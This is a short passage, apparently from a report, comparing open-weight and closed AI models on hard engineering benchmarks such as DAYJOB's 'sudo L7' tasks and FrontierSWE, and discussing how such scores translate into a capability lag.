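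K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matches Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index but trails it on a test of engineering judgment. The test is a set of 60 tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* called "sudo L7", after a very senior grade of software engineer. It requires agents to find their way around unfamiliar systems, choose a design and recognize when correct code shouldn't be released. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, compared with 32.2% for Fable 5.1 and 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so low scores on this test aren't limited to open-weight models.

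The hardest tests thus suggest a longer lag than the averaged indices do for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but not consistently for K3 or K3.1 Pro. The look-back rule stops working when a test is so hard that an open model solves none of it, because every closed model does at least that well. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, solved no Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks before Mehta and colleagues retrained the model.

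Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a newer test of much longer work, with 34 tasks budgeted at up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Models run in a single minimal scaffold and score from 0 to 100%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. To convert these scores into a lag in months, evaluators would also have to run closed models from late 2025 and early 2026, which few new benchmarks include.
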